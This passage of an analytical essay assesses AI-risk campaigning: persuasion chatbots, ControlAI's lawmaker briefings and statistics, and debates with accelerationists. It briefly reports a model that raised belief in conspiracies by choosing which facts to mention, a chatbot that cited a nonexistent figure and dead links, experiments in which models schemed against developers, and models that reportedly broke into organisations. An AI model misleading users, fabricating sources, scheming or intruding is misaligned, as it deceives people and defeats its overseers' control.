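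Experiments suggest that the fraction can be close to 1. Argyle and colleagues had the same model argue against whatever each participant believed, so it moved some people to the left on immigration and others to the right. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested falsehoods by telling a model to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. In the first experiments, the model could raise belief as well as lower it. The researchers then told it to use only accurate information. Arguing against the theory was as effective as before, lowering belief by 11 points, but the effect of arguing for it fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points.

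The researchers' accuracy rule worked partly because the model refused to argue for the conspiracy in 15% of conversations, and partly because its arguments were weaker when it complied. This gives some support to Samin's answer to Turner that the method does depend on being right, because his chatbot uses valid and rigorous arguments. In his advice on conversations, Samin adds that honesty is his side's advantage, because if both sides compete with misleading arguments, the side with more money will win, and AI companies have far more money than he does.

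However, the effect was still 4.6 points, so a model told to stick to accurate information can make people believe something false, perhaps by choosing which facts to mention. And Samin's chatbot doesn't always stick to the facts. A critic writing as titotal called it a "lying propaganda bot" after finding that it had attributed a figure of 69% and a passage to a paper that contained neither, and had given links that led nowhere. Samin replied that the page warns users about invented links, that such questions are rare, and that in the same conversation the chatbot had said that surveys do not show overwhelming agreement among researchers. He also objected that nobody had programmed it to lie. That fairly answers the accusation of dishonesty, but a user who believed the 69% figure was still misinformed.

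Samin's organisations collect data on which arguments work best with different groups. If they kept whichever version of the chatbot scored highest, they would be doing by hand roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues did with their second model, and the chatbot could become less accurate without their noticing. They would need someone to check each version's claims as well as count its ratings.

Samin also conceded to Turner that someone could alter the chatbot's instructions to make it argue for anything, so he shares them only with organisations he trusts. One commenter thought the risk of misuse was a poor reason to reject the chatbot, because almost any useful tool could be misused. He added that the chatbot's arguments might favour the truth even if someone could easily adapt its code to produce arguments that don't. But keeping the instructions secret also prevents outsiders from checking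 whether they favour valid arguments over persuasive ones.

Another commenter asked how well such a chatbot could convince people that AI is *not* a serious risk. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups otherwise identical chatbots that argue opposite sides under the same rule about accuracy, and having independent fact-checkers read the transcripts. Samin's organisations claim that their side wins when both sides can present their arguments. The little evidence available suggests the opposite, since the sceptics gained votes at the Munk Debate and AI Impacts' brief counterarguments seem to have outweighed the arguments that came before them, but neither result is strong enough to settle the question.

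## Briefing legislators

A legislator who becomes worried about AI can question a minister, table an amendment or vote for a ban, so one legislator may merit more of a campaigner's time than several thousand visitors to a chatbot. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has briefed British parliamentarians individually since late 2024. It asks each of them for a public signature, which lets it count how many sign.

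### Forty-five minutes and a list of names

García Martínez (2025), who leads these briefings, explains the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed just over 70 politicians. A little over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament. She started with politicians known to be interested in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to the others too, and kept writing when they didn't answer. More of them agreed to meet her than she had expected.

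Most of the politicians knew AI only from occasionally using something like ChatGPT. An MP has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Several politicians were glad to have 45 minutes to ask basic questions.

García Martínez begins by quoting the CAIS statement and handing over the list of people who signed it. If she opened with her own claim that AI might cause extinction, she would have to prove it as an adviser nobody had heard of. She then explains that developers grow AI systems rather than build them, describes experiments in which models schemed against their developers, and points out that the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft must show that their products are safe. She also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove that AI systems are safe before releasing them.

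Expert opinion did little to persuade AI Impacts' readers, but it may be more useful to politicians, who have to defend their positions to voters and colleagues and can easily cite a list of famous scientists.

Some parliamentarians suspected that the chief executives on the list were advertising their own products. García Martínez answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One politician was sure that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. García Martínez suggests asking politicians who believe this whether boards always prevent harm.

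By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, 14 of them to staff alone. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues, and the number of supporters grew faster. She also learned to mention possible next steps earlier, because one parliamentarian had interrupted her to ask what he was supposed to do.

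The American campaign is newer. ControlAI reports that since mid-2025 it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff" and helped constituents send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. In the spring of 2026, the first figure broke down into 18 members of Congress, plus staff in more than 90 offices. Across all countries, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026). These totals don't show how many of the people briefed accepted the argument.

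### What the 48.5% counts

The usual evidence that the briefings work is a conversion rate of about 48.5%, from a 2026 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and was co-founded by some of ControlAI's staff. They disclose these ties and that ControlAI could comment on their draft.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, and the group had held more than 160 meetings. Some politicians signed by email without a meeting, or before their meeting began, so the 78% ratio of signatories to meetings is misleading. The 48.5% figure covers only politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign.

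An invented breakdown of the 125 signatures shows how much the choice matters. Suppose ControlAI wrote to 800 politicians and met 160. Of those it met, 20 had already signed, 68 signed afterwards and 72 never signed. Another 37 signed by email without a meeting.

| Who is counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories, divided by meetings | 125 / 160 | 78.1% |
| Signed after meeting, among those met who had not yet signed | 68 / 140 | 48.6% |
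| Signed after meeting, among everyone met | 68 / 160 | 42.5% |
| Signed after meeting, among everyone contacted | 68 / 800 | 8.5% |

Campaigners need the last rate to decide how many emails to send, and one of the two above it to decide how many meetings to hold. None of the four is a treatment effect, because reading the statement is enough for some politicians to sign. Some signed without a meeting, and some of those who signed after a briefing must also have needed only the statement. If 15% of those who accepted a meeting would have signed without one, the briefing itself would account for about 34 of the 48.5 percentage points. Politicians who give up 45 minutes to hear about AI are also likely to be more open to the argument than those who ignore the email.

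The rate was lower a year earlier, when García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed. She may have become better at explaining the risk, but the lawmakers she met later could also see that colleagues had signed, and supporters had introduced some of them to her. The earlier figure probably also left out lawmakers who signed months after their meeting.

The analysis also puts the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That implies a total of roughly 1,400, about the size of the Commons and the Lords together. The analysis therefore seems to count the 32 signatories from the devolved legislatures but leave those legislatures out of the total. Among Westminster members alone, the share would be about 6.6%.

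### What a signature reveals about belief

ControlAI's statement first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

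The first part of the statement is true whether or not the experts are right, so a politician can sign it without sharing their view. An MP who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, but worries about hackers and thinks governments should keep their promises, could honestly sign all of it.

The statement is also milder than the policies ControlAI wanted at the time, and signing it did not mean endorsing them. García Martínez, answering questions on LessWrong as leticiagarcia (2025), listed licences for training any model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a regulator able to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

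However, signing does carry a risk. ControlAI asks supporters only for a quick email, but it then publishes their names and photographs beside a statement about extinction, and opponents could mock them for it. García Martínez is right to trust signatures more than compliments, because parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time.

A signature is therefore good evidence that a politician will support the campaign in public, but weak evidence of what they believe. To measure belief, someone other than ControlAI would have to ask politicians in confidence, before the briefing and again some weeks later, how likely they think extinction is.

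Legislators who are easily persuaded to support action on AI risk may also be easily persuaded to drop it. One LessWrong reader argued that if a small group could get officials to act by frightening them, lobbyists with something to offer would get even more from them. Another replied that this made politicians sound like ducklings that follow whoever reaches them first. Following up with the politicians after they had heard from the industry would help settle whether their support lasts.

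### From signatures to a bill

ControlAI describes its work as a funnel that runs from outreach to briefing, signature, public statement and action in Parliament. The work has led to several such actions.

| Event | ControlAI's part | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Two House of Lords debates, January 2026 | Had briefed peers; claims credit for both | Peers questioned ministers; one debate concerned an international moratorium |
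| Hearings in the Canadian Parliament | Had briefed lawmakers; two of its staff testified | Members heard evidence on superintelligence |
| Amendment NC12 to a British cybersecurity bill, March 2026 | Advised on the text | The Commons had not considered it by early May |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, September 2026 | Wrote the text | The government opposes it |

ControlAI has the strongest claim to credit for the bill, which it wrote. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had earlier drafted NC12, introduced it on 8 September as a private member's bill, meaning one that the government has not sponsored. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security by overcoming or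 evading human authorities. As with the statement, an MP can therefore support the bill without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

The Canadian hearings are also fairly clearly connected to the briefings. One ControlAI staff member had met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months, and the committee would have been less likely to invite two people from ControlAI if it had never heard of the organisation.

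The Lords debates are harder to attribute to ControlAI. ControlAI says in its *2025 Impact report* that it "sparked" them. García Martínez is more careful, adding that sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development had also made parliamentarians take notice.

By September, influences other than the briefings had become much stronger. After the Hugging Face incident in July, Anthropic found that its models had also broken into three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) presents Sobel's bill as following these incidents. A week after he introduced it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The briefings may have prepared some of them to see the incidents as a warning, but the incidents could also have alarmed people ControlAI had never met.

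Burnham's government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It has also rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. NC12 would have given ministers something close to one, the power to order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. Sobel's bill was scheduled for its second reading on 13 November 2026, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

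ControlAI mostly briefs politicians who can raise an issue but don't run the government. Ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI, according to the Effective Altruism Forum analysis. The analysis sensibly cautions that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and that the comparison isn't like for like.

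The analysis also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of them, with fewer advantages. That conclusion depends partly on who is counted, because only about half of ControlAI's 93 signatories at Westminster were MPs. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, though it had support from Boris Johnson and a sympathetic press. It is also uncertain how long ControlAI took. The analysis counts sixteen months from December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings began in September 2024. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign is a more demanding comparison, because it ended with a climate law after three and a half years.

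Success in drafting laws can also give opponents something to attack. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links the British bill and a similar American one to growing fears that AI will escape human control. But the conservative site RedState, in *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), quotes TIME as reporting that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one, then repeats a writer's claim that the American bill "was drafted in London". That claim overstates ControlAI's reported role, but when ControlAI claims credit for a bill, it almost inevitably helps people who want to call the bill foreign.

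### Emails to 7,300 offices

ControlAI has no comparison group of politicians that it deliberately did not contact. A US field experiment did have one, although it tested emails rather than meetings, and the emails did not mention extinction. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe working with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email the offices of more than 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the country.

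Each office received one of six emails, assigned at random. Some contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also emphasised either economic and international competition or ethical and social effects. All six invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

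Schiff and Schiff registered their plan in advance. They recorded whether anyone clicked on the links, signed up for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, which they treat as equally effective. Legislators also responded as much to ethical subjects as to economic ones, regardless of party.

These increases are relative. If 5% of the control offices had clicked, a 34% increase would raise that to 6.7%, or 17 more offices in every thousand. That is still worthwhile for a campaigner who can send emails almost for free.

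*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) also reports that legislators engaged far more if their legislature had more staff and money, or if their state had not yet passed laws on AI. Legislators new to the subject may be the easiest to interest, but the legislatures that most needed information had the least time to read it.

Clicking on a link shows interest but doesn't establish agreement. A legislator who thinks AI regulation is foolish might open a fact sheet to see what its supporters are planning, and in many offices a member of staff probably clicked the link. A message can even attract attention while reducing support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. The experiment's click results therefore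 give ControlAI a reason to try stories in its emails, but not to expect more signatures from them.

### Plain talk or a milder request

People who worry about extinction from AI disagree about whether to say so to politicians. Nate Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that they should, loudly and often. He thinks an advocate who seems ashamed of his view invites listeners to dismiss it. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest warning anyone else would offer was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everybody out, perhaps starting within three years.

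Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its authors to say openly that it concerned extinction and to give it stronger powers. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of its authors, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians had treated it as ordinary regulation of a promising industry. He thought it looked suspicious to propose annual paperwork to prevent the death of everyone on Earth.

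Soares admits the veto fits both views. One critic thought a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have changed sides to support it. The critic also believed Washington had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved. Soares replied that he had found congressional staff receptive as early as the summer of 2023. He also remembered expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. On that account, he and the critic agree that candour would have lost votes, but disagree about whether it would have been worth losing them.

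As evidence that candour works, Soares cites endorsements of his book with Yudkowsky. He approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. The 95% Wilson interval for five out of seven is 36% to 92%. Soares also reports that few of the celebrities he emailed replied, and that most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book in private. His friend was impressed by the endorsements but noted that courage might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025.

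ControlAI's signatures are better evidence than the endorsements. When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but 125 politicians later did. The signatures don't prove that candour was the best strategy, because ControlAI never offered a comparable group a milder statement, which might have attracted twice as many names. The statement is also less blunt than Soares would probably like, since it attributes the word "extinction" to experts.

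Some of the disagreement is about what a politician's signature is meant to achieve. A campaigner who wants votes for safety reports may lose some by mentioning extinction, but one who wants a worldwide ban will have to mention it eventually. A politician who signed up to prevent cyberattacks might then feel misled.

### Can a warning start a race?

Mikhail Samin, whose chatbot argues that AI poses an extinction risk, wrote in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (2023) that some campaigning might do more harm than good. He worried most about laws passed for reasons other than extinction risk. If politicians regulate AI only because it can help someone build a biological weapon, companies may solve that problem, satisfy the law and keep working towards a system that kills everybody. Campaigners would then have to explain to politicians that they had been worried about something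 else all along.

He also feared that warnings about dangerous abilities would tempt governments to acquire them. To an intelligence agency, an AI that will soon be able to hack almost anything sounds like something it should own. He expected such agencies to hear claims about AI's power ten times louder than claims about its danger. He therefore wanted campaigners to explain that the system itself could escape control, in which case owning it would offer no protection.

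Samin later added two notes to the post, saying first that he had somewhat updated his views and then that he had changed his mind further, though he thought the post still communicated something useful. The post is best read as a statement of the worry rather than of his present opinion.

Several readers had disagreed with Samin at the time. One pointed out that campaigners can support modest laws and talk about extinction as well. Another thought that even flawed regulation would get politicians used to treating AI as a dangerous industry. The second reader estimated an 80% chance that AI would improve slowly enough for society to react. In that case he gave modest regulation a 50% chance of preventing disaster, and if AI improved suddenly he gave it none. He gave a more radical strategy a 5% chance either way. Modest regulation therefore had a 40% chance overall (0.8 × 50%), and on his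 figures it remains the better choice unless the chance of slow progress falls below 10%. Samin rejected the assumptions because he expected that an AI as good as the best human hackers could kill everyone.

Politicians' statements since then give some support to the worry about a race. Soares quotes J.D. Vance, who was asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. In Britain, the Labour peer Luciana Berger leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her definition of success as recognition of superintelligence as a threat, together with "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities". The two demands show how easily a politician can take alarm about AI as a reason to have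 more of it, although she may have wanted the investment before anyone briefed her, and a country can develop useful AI without building superintelligence.

ControlAI tries to prevent this by distinguishing specialised AI, which it praises, from superintelligence, which it wants banned everywhere. It refuses to support measures that do not address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, dismisses merely slowing down for the same reason. ControlAI could check whether listeners remember the distinction by asking them a month later what they think the government should do.

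### Randomising the order of the meetings

ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by randomising the order in which it approaches legislators. It would not have to give up any briefings, because a small team cannot approach everyone at once anyway. The team would list several hundred politicians it had never contacted, randomly pick half to approach in the first four months, and approach the rest afterwards. At the end of the four months, the second half would serve as the control group. This would work even if another incident like the attack on Hugging Face had happened in the meantime, since both halves would have been exposed to it.

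To measure the outcome, a university could send both halves the same short questionnaire and the same invitation to sign an independent letter. The team can't use its own statement for this, because the second half wouldn't have seen it. Researchers could also search parliamentary records for questions and speeches about losing control of AI. The researchers would have to count everyone in the first half, including those who never answered ControlAI's emails.

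If 10% of the first half signed the letter and 2% of the second, about 135 politicians in each half would be enough for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller effect, or a question about belief that few politicians answered, would require many more. ControlAI has already contacted much of the British Parliament, but American state legislatures have more than 7,000 members.

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, showed that legislators will take part in a similar study. He worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and met about 75 of its members. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random. For each bill, about a quarter of the legislators heard the briefing and the rest served as the control group.

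The main difficulty is that politicians talk to each other. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the host notes that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. If briefed members persuade those still waiting, the two groups' views will become more alike and the test will underestimate the briefings' effect. ControlAI relies on this spread, since its supporters introduce it to their colleagues. Researchers could randomise whole state legislatures instead of individuals, which would keep most conversations within one group but require many legislatures.

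The same test could address the disputes about strategy. Researchers could mention extinction in half of the first emails and only cyberattacks in the other half, then count how many politicians in each group accepted a meeting and later signed the independent letter. They could also ask the politicians whether the government should spend more on building powerful AI. If those who had heard only about AI's power wanted more spending than those who had heard that nobody can control it, that would be some evidence for Samin's old worry.

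## Accelerationists: their arguments and attempts to change their minds

Unlike most of the politicians ControlAI briefed, accelerationists have already thought a lot about AI, and many have often heard the argument for extinction risk. Explaining it again is unlikely to help unless the campaigner knows which part they reject, which varies from person to person.

### From a tweet to a manifesto

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that several users replied by asking what it was. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another pseudonymous poster, set out the ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The investor Joe Lonsdale, a sympathetic interviewer, writes that Verdon wanted a cultural counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements".

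A self-described radical libertarian said in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that he had looked for a reason not to call himself an e/acc and found none. He liked the movement's politics and saw it as a revival of older enthusiasms such as mind uploading and settling space.

The movement's richest admirer was probably Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI. He put Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023).

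### Growth, competition and machine heirs

Verdon and bayeslord argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and use it up faster, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are all examples. They conclude that thermodynamics favours the growth of civilisation, and they want to speed up that growth.

Accelerationists also distrust central control. They argue that societies are too complicated for a regulator to predict, whereas competing companies can try many things and keep what works. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members' fitness varies more. From this they infer that regulation slows adaptation by making companies more alike. Marc Andreessen makes a similar argument, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that no central planner can gather the knowledge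 scattered through an economy.

Someone worried about extinction can accept all this for ordinary technologies. But competition corrects mistakes by letting some competitors fail while the others carry on, so it can't correct a mistake that kills everybody.

Andreessen's second theme is the cost of delay. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI would have prevented a form of murder. (The headline of 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* goes slightly further than he did.)

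Andreessen had dealt with extinction at more length that June in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where he called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive. He also complained that people who predict doom offer no testable hypothesis and can't say what would prove them wrong. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen had earlier promised every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI is only code.

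Accelerationists disagree about whether machines should succeed humans. Verdon and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to move into machines to reach the stars. Andreessen says that the machines work for us, and he wants a human population of at least 50 billion. Even Verdon doesn't want everyone to die. A sympathetic commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called that accusation a smear, saying that Verdon doesn't expect a murderous AI and thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less.

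### Facts, values and trust

These beliefs call for different replies.

| What some accelerationists say | Kind of disagreement | What could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no goals, so it won't turn on people | Fact | Tests and incidents in which AI acts against instructions |
| Machines will overtake people slowly | Fact | Measurements of how fast AI is improving |
| Delay costs lives | Fact and value | Estimates of the benefits lost and the risk avoided |
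| Regulation will hand power to governments or a few companies | Trust | Rules that need no powerful new authority |
| People who warn of doom profit from it | Trust | Warnings from people who lose money by giving them |
| Intelligence matters more than the human species | Value | Questions about which successors would be worth having |

The argument about delay is easier to judge with numbers. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million / 8 billion). Andreessen could accept this calculation and still oppose the delay, because he thinks the risk is imaginary. Others might think the risk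 is real but doubt that a year's delay would reduce it. Campaigners don't address either objection by describing how terrible extinction would be.

Andreessen's request for a testable hypothesis is reasonable. Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but the sceptics and worried researchers in the Forecasting Research Institute's project agreed on events to watch for, such as evaluators finding that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. Campaigners could ask Andreessen what would convince him that people had lost control of an AI system.

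Distrust is harder to overcome. Andreessen borrows an economists' theory about Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported for profit. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulations that keep out competitors. Showing him the chief executives' signatures on the CAIS statement would confirm his suspicion. Independent researchers might not be much more persuasive, since he also counts people paid to study AI risk as bootleggers.

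Molly White argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that e/acc and effective altruism both put a "thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's old impulses. If she is right about e/acc, refuting its philosophy won't change the mind of anyone whose fortune depends on building AI quickly.

Facts alone can't settle whether growth is good in itself. One commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but prefers to explain how her body will nourish the soil, since that is the will of the universe. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a critic reports telling e/accs that the universe's tendency to do something doesn't make it good. They replied that fighting the universe was pointless because you would lose. But even if acceleration is inevitable, that doesn't make it good, and it wouldn't need a movement to promote it.

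Even so, Verdon and bayeslord accept machine heirs partly because of a factual claim. They say there is no need to worry about "zombies", meaning intelligent machines without consciousness, because conscious machines would outcompete them. Evidence that unconscious machines can compete just as well would give someone who values consciousness a reason to slow down, even if they came to care no more about human beings than before.

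### An accelerationist who agrees about the danger

In 2023, George Hotz, a programmer known for hacking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, debated Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture. Hotz began by agreeing, in stronger language, that humanity was in serious trouble. He said he agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky about everything up to attacking data centres.

Hotz was afraid that a small group of people would have superintelligence when he did not. He said that farmers rule chickens because farmers are cleverer, and that he did not want to be a chicken. He therefore wanted everyone to have access to powerful AI, and hoped that his own would protect him from other people's.

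Leahy agreed that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than extinction. But he thought nobody would get a superintelligence to help them, because nobody knows how to control one. Without a solution, he expected the machines to fight or cooperate with one another and ignore people. He thought a group of clever researchers might solve the problem in about ten years, and wanted limits on computing power in the meantime. Later in the debate, he suggested that people might coordinate well enough to stop anyone from building a hypothetical "quark destroyer". Hotz replied that this would take "some unbelievable degree of tyranny and I'd rather die".

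A campaigner who measured only Hotz's p(doom) might conclude that Hotz needed no persuading. Raising it further could make him keener to have his own powerful AI. He would be more likely to respond to a plan for limiting dangerous AI without tyranny, though such a plan may not exist.

### Ninety minutes with Yudkowsky

Hotz debated Yudkowsky on 15 August 2023, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderating. Hotz accepted that AI could improve itself and that a very intelligent system might have any goal. He denied that AI running on a server farm could suddenly become powerful enough to kill everyone with microscopic robots. Yudkowsky answered that AI didn't have to improve that fast, so long as it ended up far ahead of people. He conceded that killing everyone with a biological weapon would be difficult. Both men found the idea of an international authority over AI chips terrifying, although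 Yudkowsky wants one.

Hotz kept returning to speed. The day after the debate, writing as geohot in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he estimated that the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power and that all human brains together had 160,000. The machines would therefore need log₂(160,000 / 2), or about 16, doublings to catch up. He thought their total doubled about every four years, so catching up would take about 65 years.

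A commenter on *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate* thought Hotz had overestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of 10 to 100. Correcting for that would still leave machines 39 to 52 years from overtaking humanity in total computing power. But if computing power doubled every year, they would need only 16 years, even with Hotz's figure for the brain. Evidence about chip production would therefore be more likely to change his forecast than an argument about neurons. Yudkowsky thought the totals were misleading anyway, because people combine their brainpower badly. He said no number of people could beat the best chess program.

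They also disagreed about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would find a way to cooperate and would leave people out. Hotz was 99% sure that complex systems in the real world couldn't cooperate in this way. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had proved that simple programs can cooperate if they can read each other's code, but Hotz pointed out that nobody wants to give their code to an opponent in a negotiation.

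Hotz was delighted to find an empirical disagreement. But it was probably not a crux, because he had shown little sign that losing the point would make him want to slow AI down. When Patel asked why a world of warring superintelligences would be safe for people, Hotz gave no clear answer. He had already said that if the machines attacked humanity much later, that would be a problem for future generations. At the end of his post, he wrote "that sounds awesome!" about the prospect of an economy that doubles every two years.

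### Verdon meets Leahy

Verdon debated Leahy in early 2024. A blogger critical of e/acc took detailed notes and was surprised by how similar the two men's worldviews were. Verdon granted that he valued things besides growth and the capture of energy. Campaigners could build on that concession by asking accelerationists what else they value and whether faster AI will protect it.

Both men called it a good discussion. Then, according to the same blogger, Verdon accused Leahy online of grandstanding and of calling for violence, because Leahy had talked about society enforcing limits on competition. The blogger checked the transcript and found no call for violence. Verdon had many followers who enjoyed his attacks on "doomers", so he had more to lose from publicly changing his mind than a stranger at a party.

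It seems that nobody surveyed viewers before and after any of these debates. The participants' own statements also give little evidence that they changed their minds, since they may have already believed some of what they conceded. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that people in such debates never isolate their disagreement. He wanted them to identify one point, hear both sides and decide whether they had resolved it before moving on. Hotz instead tended to raise an objection, hear Yudkowsky's usual reply and change the subject.

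### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes a position between the camps. He calls it d/acc, for defensive or decentralised acceleration, and wants to speed up technology that helps people protect themselves, such as vaccines and encryption, without concentrating power or losing control of AI. In November 2024 he gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), at a one-day d/acc summit held at an Ethereum conference.

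Buterin debated Verdon in 2026 on a podcast run by the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. The a16z crypto show's description of the episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, sums up e/acc as "go faster" and d/acc as "accelerate, but carefully". According to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Buterin compared a single company or state controlling the most advanced AI to a nuclear monopoly, and Verdon answered that competition spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. Both men fear concentrated power, so at least part of their disagreement is about what prevents it, which is a question of fact. Judging by the show's chapter list, they spent only about eight minutes of a discussion of more than an hour and a half on whether to slow AI down.

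Accelerationists might listen to Buterin where they would not listen to Yudkowsky, because Buterin shares their enthusiasm for technology and their dislike of central authority. This is only a guess, and Hewitt and colleagues found that common ideas about messengers did little to predict which political advertisements worked. Defensive technology also might not answer Leahy's worry. Encryption protects people from thieves and governments, but it is much less clear what would protect them from an AI that nobody can control. Hotz said that encryption favours the defender and nuclear weapons favour the attacker, and that he didn't know which AI would favour.

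### Three out of four at an event

Mikhail Samin's claim about accelerationists is the most encouraging one for campaigners. In a short biography, he mentions "changing minds of 3/4 people I talked to at an e/acc event". If he means three people out of four, the 95% Wilson interval is about 30% to 95%. If he means a proportion, such as 15 out of 20, the interval is about 53% to 89%. Even the lower figures would be impressive if the people were committed accelerationists who really changed their views.

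The figure comes from a line in a biography, and Samin doesn't present it as the result of a study. He may remember the conversations accurately, but anyone who wants to rely on the figure would need to know more about them.

It is unclear what Samin asked people. "You've changed my mind" could mean that someone now favours an international ban, or only that they no longer think the worry is silly. If Samin asked the question himself at the end of a friendly conversation, some people may have answered out of politeness. He doesn't mention contacting anyone later.

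The guests may not have been accelerationists either. People also go to such events to find investors, meet friends or satisfy their curiosity, and those willing to discuss extinction with a stranger were probably more open-minded than the other guests. It is also unclear whether anyone acted differently afterwards, for instance by turning down a job or supporting a law they had opposed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their median forecast barely changed. A success rate of three in four after one conversation is therefore easier to believe if "changing minds" meant a small shift in opinion, or if the listeners had never heard the argument properly.

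Samin could test the claim cheaply:

1. At several accelerationist events, a researcher unconnected with him recruits 30 people who are willing to have a 15-minute conversation about AI.
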